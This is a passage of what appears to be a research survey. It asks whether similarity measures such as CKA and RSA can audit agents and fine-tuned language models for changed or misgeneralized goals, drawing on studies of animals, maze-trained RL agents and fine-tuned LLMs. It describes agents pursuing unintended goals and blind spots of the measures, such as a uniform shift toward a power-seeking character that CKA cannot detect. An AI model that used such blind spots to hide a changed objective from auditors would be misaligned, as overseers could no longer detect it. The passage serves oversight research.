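Fascianelli and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train 80 recurrent networks on a version of the task so that they could study more individuals. The networks had the same architecture but different starting weights and trial sequences. Training stopped once a network completed at least 99% of trials and got at least 90% of those right. Some networks needed tens of thousands of trials to reach these thresholds, and others needed hundreds of thousands.

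For each network, the researchers subtracted the decoding accuracy for the rule from that for shape, so a positive difference meant the network resembled Monkey 1. The longer a network had trained, the lower this difference tended to be (a correlation of −0.52, or −0.48 using generalisation scores instead). They suggest that fast learners kept much of the structure of their inputs, in which shape is explicit, while slow learners had time to reorganise their activity around the rule. The monkeys fit this pattern, because Monkey 2 tended to repeat its previous choice and needed longer training. But nobody had recorded data during the monkeys' training, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

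Networks that encoded shape more strongly than the rule also tended to have reaction times that depended more on shape. The correlation was 0.35 for decoding accuracy and 0.39 for generalisation scores. With 80 networks, a relationship this strong is unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for only 12–15% of the variation, so how a single network encodes the task is only a rough guide to its reaction times.

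None of this is evidence of different goals. Both monkeys worked for the same drop of liquid, all the networks trained on the same reward, and grouping the cues by shape or by rule leads to the same choices. The two strategies should produce different behavior when an animal meets new cues for the old rules, which Monkey 2 would probably learn faster. Fascianelli and colleagues did not test this.

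### Why it helped to name the variables

A single similarity score, such as RSA's, might also have shown that the monkeys differed, but a low score would not have given the researchers a reason to group the reaction times by shape and by rule. They did average each animal's decoding accuracy across all 35 splits. The average was higher for Monkey 1, which fits the idea of a memorised table, but from that alone they would not have known what specifically to check.

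The invented agents A and B illustrate the same advantage. Suppose each unit's activation varies randomly between visits to the same state, with a standard deviation of 2. A linear classifier could then read the coin's position correctly 93% of the time from agent A and 69% of the time from agent B, and these percentages would be reversed for the wall. The CKA between the agents' average activations is still 0.91. The classifier's accuracies show that the agents differ on the coin and the wall, which suggests which levels to test them on.

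Testing every split partly solves the problem of not knowing which variables matter, since the researchers did not have to choose shape and rule in advance. But it covers only what the experiment varied. The number of splits also grows quickly, from 35 with eight conditions to 6,435 with 16, so an auditor who tests them all has to allow for many chance results.

### Rats that decide by different mechanisms

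Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, found variation among rats in a different kind of task. On each trial, a rat heard 1.3 seconds of randomly timed sound pulses, each from the left or the right and either high or low in pitch. In some blocks of trials, the rat had to turn towards the side with more pulses and ignore pitch. In others, it had to ignore location and turn right if most pulses were high and left if most were low. The rats performed uniformly well. The researchers recorded from 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats.

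Their theory treats the evidence collected so far as a position along a line in the space of neural activity, called the choice axis. A pulse pushes the activity in some direction **i**, possibly off the line. The connections between neurons then pull it back, but not necessarily to where it started. Its final movement along the line is the dot product **s** · **i**, where **s**, the selection vector, summarises the effect of those connections. To do the task, a rat needs a pulse to have a larger effect when its feature is relevant than when it is irrelevant. That difference has three parts:

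$$\Delta(\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{i}) = \bar{\mathbf{s}}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{i}_{\parallel} + \bar{\mathbf{s}}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{i}_{\perp} + \Delta\mathbf{s}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{i}}.$$

Here Δ is the difference between the two contexts and a bar is the average over them. The first part is a change in the input along the choice axis, the second a change in the input at right angles to that axis, and the third a change in the connections' effect. An invented two-dimensional example, whose first coordinate is position on the choice axis, shows that each part alone can produce the whole difference between contexts.

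| What changes with context | Input **i**, irrelevant → relevant | Selection vector **s**, irrelevant → relevant | Choice position just after a relevant pulse | Final choice position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input along the axis | (0, 0) → (1, 0) | (1, 1) → (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Input at right angles | (0, 0) → (0, 1) | (1, 1) → (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Selection vector | (0, 1) → (0, 1) | (1, 0) → (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

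In all three cases, an irrelevant pulse ends up having no effect and a relevant one moves the choice position by 1. The cases differ only in speed, because a change in the input along the axis acts immediately while the other two mechanisms take time.

Earlier work on monkeys had favoured the third mechanism, partly because recurrent networks trained on a similar task used it and their average activity resembled the monkeys'. Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks and found that most of them also arrived at solutions close to this mechanism. But they also worked out how to build networks with any mixture of the three mechanisms, and the average activity of all these networks looked much like the monkeys'. The resemblance was therefore not evidence for one mechanism over the others.

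The response to individual pulses was more informative because it showed how quickly relevant and irrelevant evidence diverge along the choice axis. This speed varied widely between rats. It also varied within individual rats, with no apparent correlation between a rat's speed for location and its speed for pitch. A single score comparing two rats would have combined their difference in location speed with their difference in pitch speed.

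The theory also predicts that if the effect of context is immediate, a relevant pulse should affect the choice equally whether it comes early or late in the trial. If the effect is slow, context should make little difference to a pulse that comes just before the decision. Pagan and colleagues measured the neural response using pulses from the first half of each trial and the effect on choices using pulses from the second half, so the same pulses could not produce a spurious match. The two measures had the predicted negative correlation (r = −0.73, p < 0.01). The correlation is based on only 14 points, two for each of seven rats, and for either feature alone the p-value was only below 0.1. Still, this is stronger evidence than the match in the two monkeys, because the theory specified in advance which behavioural measure should correlate with which neural one.

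Pulse responses cannot distinguish between the two slow mechanisms, so they only partly identify how a rat solves the task. Like the monkeys, the rats differed in strategy, but all of them were trying to turn the correct way.

One thousand networks trained with a standard procedure covered only a small part of the range of possible solutions, and the rats were spread more widely. Similarly, a baseline of reference agents that were all trained with one procedure could make a harmless but unusual solution look suspicious if the suspect agent was trained with a different one. How much animals vary may depend on the task and the measure, since *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* (Safaie, Chang and colleagues, 2023) found dynamics shared by different individuals.

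### Different mechanisms with the same activity

Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, looked for a better way to tell these mechanisms apart. They studied networks whose connection matrix has a low rank, which means that the units influence one another through only a few independent patterns. Rank-one networks could do the rats' task only by changing the input. The researchers then designed a rank-three network that did it only by changing the selection vector. This network passed each kind of evidence through an intermediate signal on its way to the decision. The two kinds of network had indistinguishable average activity.

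The intermediate signal rises and then falls between the pulse and the decision, whereas the input only fades and the accumulated evidence persists. Zhang and colleagues used this difference to calculate how much of the networks' response to pulses consisted of such extra patterns. Across 3,892 networks trained in the ordinary way, this index had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the share of the computation done by the selection vector.

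They then showed that adding activity that plays no part in the computation disrupted their index. In the most extreme case, they built two networks that used different mechanisms but had the same neural activity, so no index computed from activity alone could distinguish them. They think the index worked on trained networks because most of the variation in those networks' activity served the task, which may not be true of brains.

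A simpler case shows how activity can be the same when mechanisms differ. If units P and Q always have equal activity, a third unit R could copy P in one network and Q in another. Recordings of all three units would be identical in the two networks, but switching off P would silence R only in the first. Recording from later layers would not help here, although it would with a shared frozen encoder. Zhang and colleagues conclude that neuroscientists may also need to disturb the activity and map the connections. Both are far easier in an artificial network, where a researcher can read every weight and switch off any unit.

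### How much trained networks vary

Recurrent networks with the same task and training procedure can also learn different strategies. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports qualitatively different solutions for every task it examined. The differences became visible when the researchers tested the networks beyond the range of their training, and only a handful of underlying mechanisms produced them. Features of the networks' activity during training partly predicted which type of solution each network had, much as with the BERT models tested on HANS.

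Huang, Singh and colleagues trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, 50 for each setting, in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They stopped training at a fixed error for each task, then compared the networks' dynamics using DSA and measured how much errors varied between networks on trials longer than those in training. Larger networks had more similar dynamics and more consistent errors. So did networks trained on more complex tasks, such as those with more signals to remember at once.

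The two measures sometimes changed in opposite directions. When the researchers made training reshape a network's internal features more, instead of relying on the random ones it started with, the dynamics became more similar but the errors on longer trials became more variable, possibly because the networks had fitted the training trials too closely. Two agents may therefore have very similar dynamics on familiar inputs and still behave differently on new ones. The results also mean that a baseline from small networks or an easy task will probably overstate how much larger networks with a harder task should differ.

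In some studies, the networks differ in performance as well as strategy. Wierda, Dora and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks*, trained 200 networks to judge whether flashes, clicks or both came faster than a reference rate. The networks differed only in their starting weights, but after training they varied widely in speed, accuracy and bias towards one answer. Fast networks had fewer silent units and more units that responded to the choice, alone or in combination with the type of stimulus. The number of units with combined responses correlated with reaction time at −0.45. These results support a link between internal activity and strategy, but behaviour alone would have been enough to distinguish these networks.

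### Neural codes that change while behaviour stays the same

A single animal's neural activity can also change over weeks without any obvious change in behavior. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, followed individual neurons in five mice for about a month. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze, where white walls at the start meant they should turn left at the end and black walls meant right. They had already learned the task and continued to perform it almost perfectly. The recordings came from the posterior parietal cortex, which helps link what an animal sees to what it does. In a separate group of mice, suppressing activity there reduced accuracy from about 85% to just above chance, so the mice probably needed this area for the task.

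Individual neurons' roles changed a great deal. Driscoll and colleagues fitted a model to predict each neuron's activity from the animal's position, running, visual cue and other variables, then tested it on later days. Only about 7% of neurons kept a consistent relationship with these variables over 10 to 20 days. Most of the others lost their role or acquired a new one, although few switched from being more active on one type of trial to being more active on the other. The population as a whole looked much the same each day, with similar shares of neurons active at particular places in the maze and a similar distribution of correlations between neurons.

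Researchers call this representational drift. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* lists reports of it, all with stable behaviour, from brain areas involved in smell, vision, hearing, movement and memory. Some drift may reflect changes that the usual behavioural measures miss. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* attributes part of it to changes in how animals take in a stimulus. But Driscoll and colleagues found that differences in running and other recorded behaviour had a small effect on their results compared with the passage of time.

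An artificial network with fixed weights cannot drift in this way, but one that continues to train can. A unit-by-unit comparison of two versions might then produce a false alarm. RSA and CKA would not be affected by drift that only rotated the whole representation. The mouse results do not establish that drift is such a rotation, because the overall statistics can stay the same even if the distances between conditions change.

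The drift may not affect later layers or brain areas. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* describes a theory in which activity changes mostly along directions that don't affect the readout. This was only partly true in the mice. A classifier trained on one day's activity to distinguish the two trial types still did better than chance on later days, but its accuracy fell as the interval grew. A classifier retrained each day did about equally well throughout the month. When an old probe stops working on a newer version of an agent, the first step should therefore be to retrain the probe. If its accuracy recovers, the agent still encodes the variable and only the format has changed. The format also changed in the mice, which kept making the same turns for the same reward.

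## What comparisons of reinforcement learning agents have found

Reinforcement learning agents can also earn the same reward with very different internal activity. Researchers have compared agents that differ only slightly, agents trained with different algorithms or in different ways, and agents trained on different tasks. These comparisons give some idea of how much each kind of difference affects the representations.

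Even when agents share a goal, a reward and an algorithm, their similarity score is only a rough guide to how similarly they behave. In *Are the proposed similarity metrics also a measure of functional similarity?*, Yellapragada (2020) trained agents to reach the opposite corner of an empty square room, using rooms of four sizes. For each pair of agents, Yellapragada compared the CKA of their features with the divergence between their action probabilities, using states from both agents' runs. Across twelve combinations of training and test rooms, the rank correlation averaged −0.72, so agents with more similar features usually had more similar action probabilities. But the correlation ranged from −0.46 to −0.92, and many pairs had the same CKA but clearly different action probabilities. Some agents were also poor at the task, so differences in competence may account for part of the correlation.

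### The same task with different learning algorithms

Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, found that agents trained with two of the best-known algorithms, deep Q-network (DQN) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), can solve the same maze while grouping its states differently. DQN learns to estimate the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. PPO adjusts the policy directly, making actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. It also trains a critic to estimate future reward, but only to make those adjustments less noisy.

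Both groupings are easiest to see on a grid with two rows and two columns, where the agent starts at the bottom left and receives a reward at the top right. The other two squares are each one step from the goal. Reflecting the grid in the diagonal from start to goal swaps them. If "up" also swaps with "right", and "down" with "left", every move has the same consequences as before. In general, a symmetry g of this kind maps states to states and actions to actions so that

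$$P(s,a,s') = P(g s,\, g a,\, g s') \quad\text{and}\quad r(s,a) = r(g s,\, g a),$$

where P is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and r is the reward. Halvagal and colleagues call two states MDP-symmetric if such a map connects them (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task). The top-left and bottom-right squares are MDP-symmetric, so a learner could treat them as a single state and solve a smaller problem.

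The second grouping puts states with the same best action together. It separates the top-left square, where the agent should go right, from the bottom-right square, where it should go up. Both moves are equally good from the start, but for an agent that goes up, the start belongs with the bottom-right square.

How agents group states can greatly affect a similarity score. Suppose two agents each have one unit that is active only at the start and one that is active only at the top left. The first agent's units have strengths of 3 and 1, so it represents the two squares next to the goal similarly. The second agent's units have strengths of 1 and 3, so it represents the two squares where it goes up similarly. Both agents can follow the same policy, but the CKA between them over the three squares where they have to act is 0.45. Shuffling the rows would give 0.58 on average.

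Halvagal and colleagues tested for the two groupings in a maze modelled on one built for mice, where reaching the goal takes six two-way choices. They trained one network with DQN and another with PPO, using the same top-down images and the same architecture except for the outputs. They then recorded each network's activations for every state and computed the cosine similarity between pairs of states. In the DQN network, MDP-symmetric states had similar activations, while states with the same best action did not have especially similar ones. The pattern was reversed in the PPO network.

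This fits what each algorithm has to learn. MDP-symmetric states are equally valuable, so a network that estimates value can represent them alike, while a network that mainly has to pick an action benefits from grouping states by action. PPO's critic also had to estimate value, using layers it shared with the actor, but its estimates were less accurate than DQN's. Halvagal and colleagues conclude that the actor's training signal dominated the shared layers.

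The two groupings would be hard to tell apart if they mostly overlapped, so the researchers measured the overlap. Only 2.4% of state pairs were MDP-symmetric, while 30% had the same best action. Of the MDP-symmetric pairs, 62% also shared a best action, which explains why the DQN network had some extra similarity between same-action states. But only 5% of the same-action pairs were MDP-symmetric, far too few to explain the PPO network's grouping.

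The algorithms also differ in that DQN learns from a store of old experience, whereas PPO learns only from what its current policy has just done. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a Deep SARSA agent, which estimates values as DQN does but learns from current experience as PPO does. In a smaller maze, its activations grouped states by MDP symmetry, like DQN's. This is good evidence that the learning objective matters more than the source of the data, although the researchers helped the SARSA agent learn by giving it extra rewards for getting closer to the goal.

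The difference between the algorithms was less clear in other games. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN and PPO networks both had similar activations for states in which they chose the same action, but only the DQN network had similar activations for mirror-image states. In Pong, the DQN network's activations for mirror-image states were only slightly more similar than the baseline, and the PPO network grouped states by action only in its later layers.

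Both maze agents were trained on the same reward and solved the maze, so the difference between their representations would be a false alarm for anyone looking for different goals. Halvagal and colleagues compared states within each network and did not compute a score between networks, but RSA and CKA compute such scores by comparing these within-network similarities. A PPO agent is therefore likely to look unusual to an auditor whose reference agents learned with DQN, even if it has the same goal.

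#### Effects on transfer

A difference in representation that has no effect on the current task may affect how an agent learns a new one. Halvagal and colleagues expected DQN's grouping to transfer better between games with mirror symmetry, so they trained agents on one of three Atari games (Breakout, Pong or Space Invaders) for 10 million steps and then moved them to another. DQN agents ended with higher scores than agents without the earlier training in five of the six pairings, while PPO agents did so in only one.

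The evidence for an effect of symmetry is weaker than that count suggests. With three seeds per condition, most of DQN's gains were no larger than the spread of the scores. The clearest gain was from Space Invaders to Breakout, where the average score rose from 4.15 to 5.45. Moving from Space Invaders to Pong halved DQN's score, from 11.78 to 5.89. Halvagal and colleagues point out that the direction of the symmetry changes between these two games. But it also changes between Breakout and Pong, where DQN's scores rose slightly with transfer either way. They describe the link between representation and transfer as a correlation, and suggest testing it by training PPO to represent MDP symmetries.

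The grouping can even change within a single model, depending on the prompt. Halvagal and colleagues asked the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to navigate a small version of the maze. Its activations grouped locations by best action however the prompt described the maze. The activations also grouped locations by MDP symmetry, beyond what depth in the maze would explain, but mainly when the prompt drew the maze as a tree. This second grouping disappeared when the prompt gave the same information as a shuffled list of connections. A comparison of two language models on the same task therefore needs the same wording for both.

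#### Actors and critics within one agent

A single agent can represent the same situation in two very different ways. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents with separate actor and critic networks on ProcGen games. They estimated how much information each network's features contained about several quantities, and compared the results with those for a shared network.

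| Information in the features about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action connects two successive states | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are successive | −96% | +324% |

An example from the paper helps explain the changes in the last row, which are the largest. In it, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The actor needs only two internal states, "accept" and "reject", and if defects occur at random, the current state doesn't help predict the next. The critic has to predict the total reward still to come, which depends on how many parts remain, and that number changes predictably from one step to the next.

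An agent's actor and critic are trained on the same reward, so low similarity between their representations is no evidence of conflicting goals. The choice of network also matters when an auditor compares two agents. The features of a shared network have to support both choosing actions and estimating value, so they may differ from those of a separate actor even if the two agents pursue the same goal.

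### Different kinds of training

Comparisons between reinforcement learning and other kinds of training involve larger differences. In *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs*, Lindsay, Merel and colleagues (2021) compared eight kinds of network with the same image-processing architecture. One was the visual part of a virtual rodent that had learned by reinforcement to climb out of a bowl, jump over gaps, tap an orb twice and search a maze for orbs. Four learned from labels to predict the reward, the current task, the rodent's orientation or all three. The other three learned without labels, two by reconstructing images and one by judging whether two images were consecutive.

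Lindsay and colleagues gave every network the same 2,048 images and used RSA to compare the networks at four layers. Similarity between differently trained networks was often close to 1 in the first layer and close to 0 in the last. On average, the reinforcement-trained network was the least similar to the others, especially in the first three layers. It was often most similar to the networks trained to identify the current task, which suggests that it too had learned to tell the four tasks apart.

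Its activity also varied along unusually many dimensions. Explaining 85% of the variance in its last layer took 22 principal components, compared with averages between 1.3 and 10.7 for the other kinds of trained network. Its individual units responded to fewer images, so most pairs of images produced almost unrelated patterns of activity.

It is hard to say how much of this difference was due to reinforcement learning. For every other kind of training, Lindsay and colleagues had three networks with different random seeds, and these matched each other closely. They had only one network trained by reinforcement learning, which came from earlier work, so they could not check whether a second would resemble it. That network had also learned as part of a larger system that had a memory and sensed its body's position, and its training images came from that system's own exploration.

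The paper suggests that the rodent used vision to identify goals and plan over longer periods. A new network trained to predict the rodent's movements did very poorly from images alone. When given body position, it explained about 40% of the variation, with or without the images. Since the tasks require vision, it is reasonable to infer that the visual signals affect behaviour in some slower way, but this doesn't locate a goal in the activations.

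#### Active inference and reward

*Deconstructing deep active inference* compares agents that have the same architecture but different training objectives. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions to minimise its expected free energy, a quantity that combines preferred outcomes with a value for information. The agents had to drag a shape to the appropriate corner of an image. One agent's critic learned to predict only reward, while the other's learned to predict reward plus a term for the mismatch between the next state the agent predicted and the state it inferred from the next image.

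When both agents always took the action their critic rated highest, only the one trained on reward alone solved the task. The other chose "down" almost every time. Despite this difference, CKA on 5,000 examples showed that the agents had very similar representations in most layers. The main exceptions were layers that output the agents' uncertainty. Those layers showed that the failing agent was confident about the results of moving down and uncertain about every other action. The researchers then checked which actions it took and found that it had learned to make its world predictable by repeating a single move.

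The same experiments also produced the opposite error, in which agents with the same objective appear to differ. When the reward-trained agent also took some random actions to explore, it solved the task, as a DQN agent did. Both had learned to maximise the same reward. Their first four layers were similar, but the CKA between the last two layers of DQN and those of the other agent's critic was below 0.4. An auditor who relied on those layers would have flagged this pair as having different objectives. Averaging over all layers might instead have led an auditor to pass the pair whose objectives and behaviour both differed.

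### Different tasks

Wijmans, Straub and colleagues (2020) made the comparison most like a test for different goals in *Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks*. They trained agents to find named objects, such as a fridge, in detailed 3D scans of real rooms. In each environment, they randomly divided the target objects into two sets, A and B, and trained several agents on each set with different seeds. The agents had the same surroundings, possible actions and form of reward, but had to find different objects.

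Wijmans and colleagues measured the distance between two agents as 1 minus their PWCCA similarity, layer by layer. The average distance between an A agent and a B agent was about the same as between two A agents or two B agents, so changing the targets had no measurable effect beyond that of changing the seed. The result held for three random divisions of the objects, in four more environments and with a second network architecture.

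A further test supported this finding. The researchers froze the visual network of an agent trained on set A and trained a new policy on top of it to find the objects in set B. The new policy learned faster than an agent trained on B from scratch. The visual network had evidently learned enough about the rooms to be useful for goals it had not been trained on.

This comparison is well designed because it has a proper baseline, but it doesn't show that different goals leave representations unchanged. Wijmans and colleagues compared only the visual network, which contained about 80% of the agent's parameters. The name of the target object entered the agent after that network, so the compared layers processed the same image in the same way whether the agent was looking for a fridge or a chair. Any signal for the current target would be in the later, recurrent layers, which they didn't compare.

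PWCCA may also have missed a difference within the visual network, because it does not compare how strongly two networks represent a shared factor. If it is as sensitive to the random seed here as Ding and colleagues found it to be in language models, differences between seeds could also hide a modest effect of the targets. Repeating the analysis with Procrustes distance and including the recurrent layers would be a more sensitive test.

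Yellapragada trained two image classifiers with a shared frozen network, one to label cats and dogs correctly and the other to swap the labels. The CKA between their features was 0.99, while the rank correlation between their outputs was −0.95.

### Agents known to have learned different goals

The agents in these comparisons differed in ways their designers chose, unlike agents that have misgeneralized their goals. CoinRun is the best-known case of misgeneralization, but maze agents are easier to study in large numbers.

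In the original maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the images to the size the agents received made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. In many mazes, the agents could not see the red line, so they could not have chosen it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and the agent could reach either without crossing the other.

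The researchers also had to allow for accidents when testing for a preference. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching one object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference. They trained 100 agents, differing only in their random seed, to reach a yellow line against a black background. When the agents were then offered a red line and a green one, about as many preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference.

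The colour channel an agent relies on does not fully explain which object it chooses. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible in only one channel. About half still chose the yellow line and half the red gem when offered both, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why.

A few training runs can also miss rare goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested their choices between eleven pairs of objects. Only one agent, Agent-439, both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Ten or twenty runs would probably have missed this preference.

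#### Predicting goals from training history

Brown and Young tried to predict what an agent will pursue from the tasks it has trained on, without looking at its activations. Their method, called latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a list w of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape in the experiment. An object's features form a vector φ with a 1 for each feature it has. The value v of the object to the agent, and the probability p that the agent goes to it when it is the only object in the maze, are

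$$v = \phi\cdot S w, \qquad p = \frac{e^{v}}{1+e^{v}},$$

where the matrix S describes how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how far it confuses one feature with another. The method simulates training by adjusting w to increase p plus τ times the entropy of the choice, which is highest when p is 0.5. The entropy term prevents the value from growing forever, since the slope of the combined objective is

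$$(1-\tau v)\,p\,(1-p)\,S^{\top}\phi.$$

This is zero when v reaches 1/τ. If training starts from w₀ and continues until then, the result is

$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi\cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\, S^{\top}\phi .$$

Suppose 1/τ is 4, all features are equally easy to learn, the agent never confuses them and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a red ring, that object already has a value of 2 because it is red. Training splits the remaining 2 equally between red and ring, leaving red at 3, ring at 1 and cross at 2. This reproduces three effects that Brown and Young observed in their agents: old values persisted, repeated features became stronger, and existing values held back the growth of new ones. The red cross now has a value of 5 and the red ring 4, so an agent choosing between them should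 pick the cross 73% of the time, even though its latest training rewarded only the ring.

Brown and Young tested the method on 298 agents with 190 different training histories. They offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each. They fitted a single model with 57 parameters to all of the agents. It predicted choices better than the alternatives they tried, including one that considered only the last training stage. When it was fitted only to agents with one training stage, it could also predict the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to have had a fairly small effect overall.

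An auditor who knows an agent's training history could start with a prediction like this, which would take less work than comparing activations. But the prediction would be the same for any two agents with the same history. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, whereas Ramanauskas and Şimşek found different goals among agents that differed only in their seeds. Comparing activations would be most useful for detecting differences that an auditor cannot predict from the training history.

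### The missing experiment

None of these studies applies a similarity measure to agents that behave alike in training but are known to have learned different goals. Halvagal, Lindsay, Wijmans and their colleagues compared activations but did not select agents by the goals they had learned. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, like Brown and Young, measured what their agents pursued but did not compare activations. Combining the two approaches would take fairly little compute. An agent in the simplified maze trains in about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, so 200 agents would take about 130 hours.

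The researcher would train all 200 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and then have each one choose between a red line and a green line. Agents that chose the same colour at least 80% of the time would form a red group and a green group. The groups would need to match in how quickly they reach the yellow line and how often they choose the same actions in ordinary mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents that preferred the red line navigated somewhat worse when both colours were present, so comparing unmatched groups could detect a difference in competence instead of a difference in goals.

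Next, the researcher would record every agent's activations on three fixed sets of mazes. The first would contain only the yellow line, as in training. The second would contain red and green lines in independent positions, and the third would contain no objects. For each layer, the researcher would compute T, the gap between within-group and between-group similarity, using both CKA and sign-reversed Procrustes distance. The researcher would then test T by shuffling the red and green labels among the agents.

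The yellow-line mazes are the most important, because an auditor who had not thought of the red and green lines would have only mazes like these. They are also the hardest test, because the agents might represent a yellow line identically. The red and green channels coincide exactly on it, as the coin and the wall do in CoinRun. A difference that appeared only in the second set would be less useful, since the agents' choices there already show their preferences.

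Several controls would help to interpret the result:

- **Known objectives.** Some agents would train to reach only a red line and others only a green one. If the measure cannot separate even these groups, failing to separate the original ones is weak evidence that their representations are alike.
- **Different algorithms.** Training another set of agents with DQN would allow a comparison between DQN and PPO agents that prefer the same colour. If they differ more than red and green agents trained with one algorithm, the measure is unsuitable for comparing agents whose algorithm is unknown.
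- **Action probabilities.** The researcher should also try to predict each agent's preference from its action probabilities in the yellow-line mazes. Activations add something only if they predict the preferences of new agents better than these probabilities do.
- **A second pair of goals.** Red and green agents may differ simply in which colour channel their first layer relies on. Training many seeds on a red cross, and then separating the agents that pursue red objects from those that pursue crosses, would test whether the result extends beyond colour channels.

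A positive result would show that the measure can detect these particular goals, but not that the activations behind the difference cause the preference. Testing for causation would require an intervention, such as transplanting weights from one agent to another and checking whether the second agent acquires the first's preference.

The 512 agents trained on a white line would allow a more realistic test, in which only one agent is under suspicion. Retraining them would take about 340 hours of processor time. The researcher could rank all 512 by their average similarity to the others in ordinary mazes and see where Agent-439 falls. The researcher would also have to check where the other outliers fall, because some of them differ from the rest in competence. If those agents were the least similar and Agent-439 ranked near the middle, the measure would be detecting poor navigation and missing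 the unusual goal.

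## What comparisons before and after fine-tuning show in language models

A fine-tuned language model starts from the original model's weights, so each unit usually still does roughly what it did before, and the two models approximately share a coordinate system. Researchers can therefore subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and study the size and direction of the change. RSA and CKA discard the direction because they ignore rotations.

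Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *REEF* that the coordinates of a model's internal representations carry over well to its fine-tuned versions. They trained a classifier to tell true answers from false ones using activations from layer 18 of Llama-2-7b. The classifier was about 80% accurate on fine-tuned versions of that model, but only about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, on unrelated models such as Mistral-7B.

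The size of a change is still a poor guide to its kind. Fine-tuning might move one model's activations three units towards shorter answers and another's three units towards compliance with harmful requests. A long course of harmless training could easily produce a larger change than either.

### CKA as a test of a model's origin

Zhang and colleagues developed REEF to catch developers who fine-tune someone else's model and present it as their own. The method computes linear CKA between the suspect model and the original, using 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Six fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7b scored between 0.995 and 0.999 at layer 18, while unrelated models scored about 0.22. Models that shared Llama's architecture but were trained from scratch on other data also scored low.

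These high scores are useful for tracing a model's origin but discouraging for detecting a changed goal. They also did not track the amount of further training. Llemma, one of the six, had trained on 700 billion further tokens, about a third as many as the original model's pretraining, and its CKA was 0.996. A version fine-tuned on only 5 million tokens of financial text scored slightly lower, at 0.995.

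CKA is sometimes further from 1. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) applied the REEF procedure to Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version, and got a CKA of 0.816. An auditor who treated any score below 0.99 as suspicious would have flagged this ordinary instruction tuning.

The largest changes tend to come late in the network. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), CKA between the original and fine-tuned versions of OLMo2-32B stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models and found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where CKA fell to between 0.7 and 0.9. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) found the largest change in the third layer from the end, and the pattern across layers was almost the same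 for three fine-tuning seeds (a correlation of 0.99). The paper calls this evidence correlational, because the layer that changes most need not be the one that causes the new behaviour.

Comparing models on inputs unrelated to the fine-tuning can miss the change. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. The two had similar activations at corresponding depths on web text, but their later layers' activations differed on instructions.

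Reinforcement learning seems to change representations less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. *PRISM* (2026) used CKA to compare three models before and after reinforcement learning, and similarity stayed above 0.998 at every layer on encyclopedia articles, web text and mathematics problems. Further training before the reinforcement learning changed the same models more, and the changes differed between models. *RL's Razor* (2025) used a variant of CKA that compares only neighbouring inputs. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and much lower after supervised fine-tuning, although both methods performed comparably on the new task.

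#### What a high score can hide

CKA cannot detect a constant shift in activations, because it subtracts each column's mean before comparing them. If fine-tuning adds the same vector c to a layer's activations on every input, the matrix X becomes X + 1cᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones. Subtracting the means removes c, so CKA between the two versions is exactly 1 however long c is. CCA and Procrustes distance miss the change for the same reason. None of these measures would detect that a model's activations had moved uniformly towards those of a power-seeking character.

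CKA also barely changes when a representation loses a weak signal. If agent A lost its wall unit, the CKA between its old and new representations would be about 0.9993, higher than the score of any of the six fine-tuned Llama models. A score near 1 after fine-tuning means that the model still separates inputs along the same main directions, but it is weak evidence that the model still has the same objectives.

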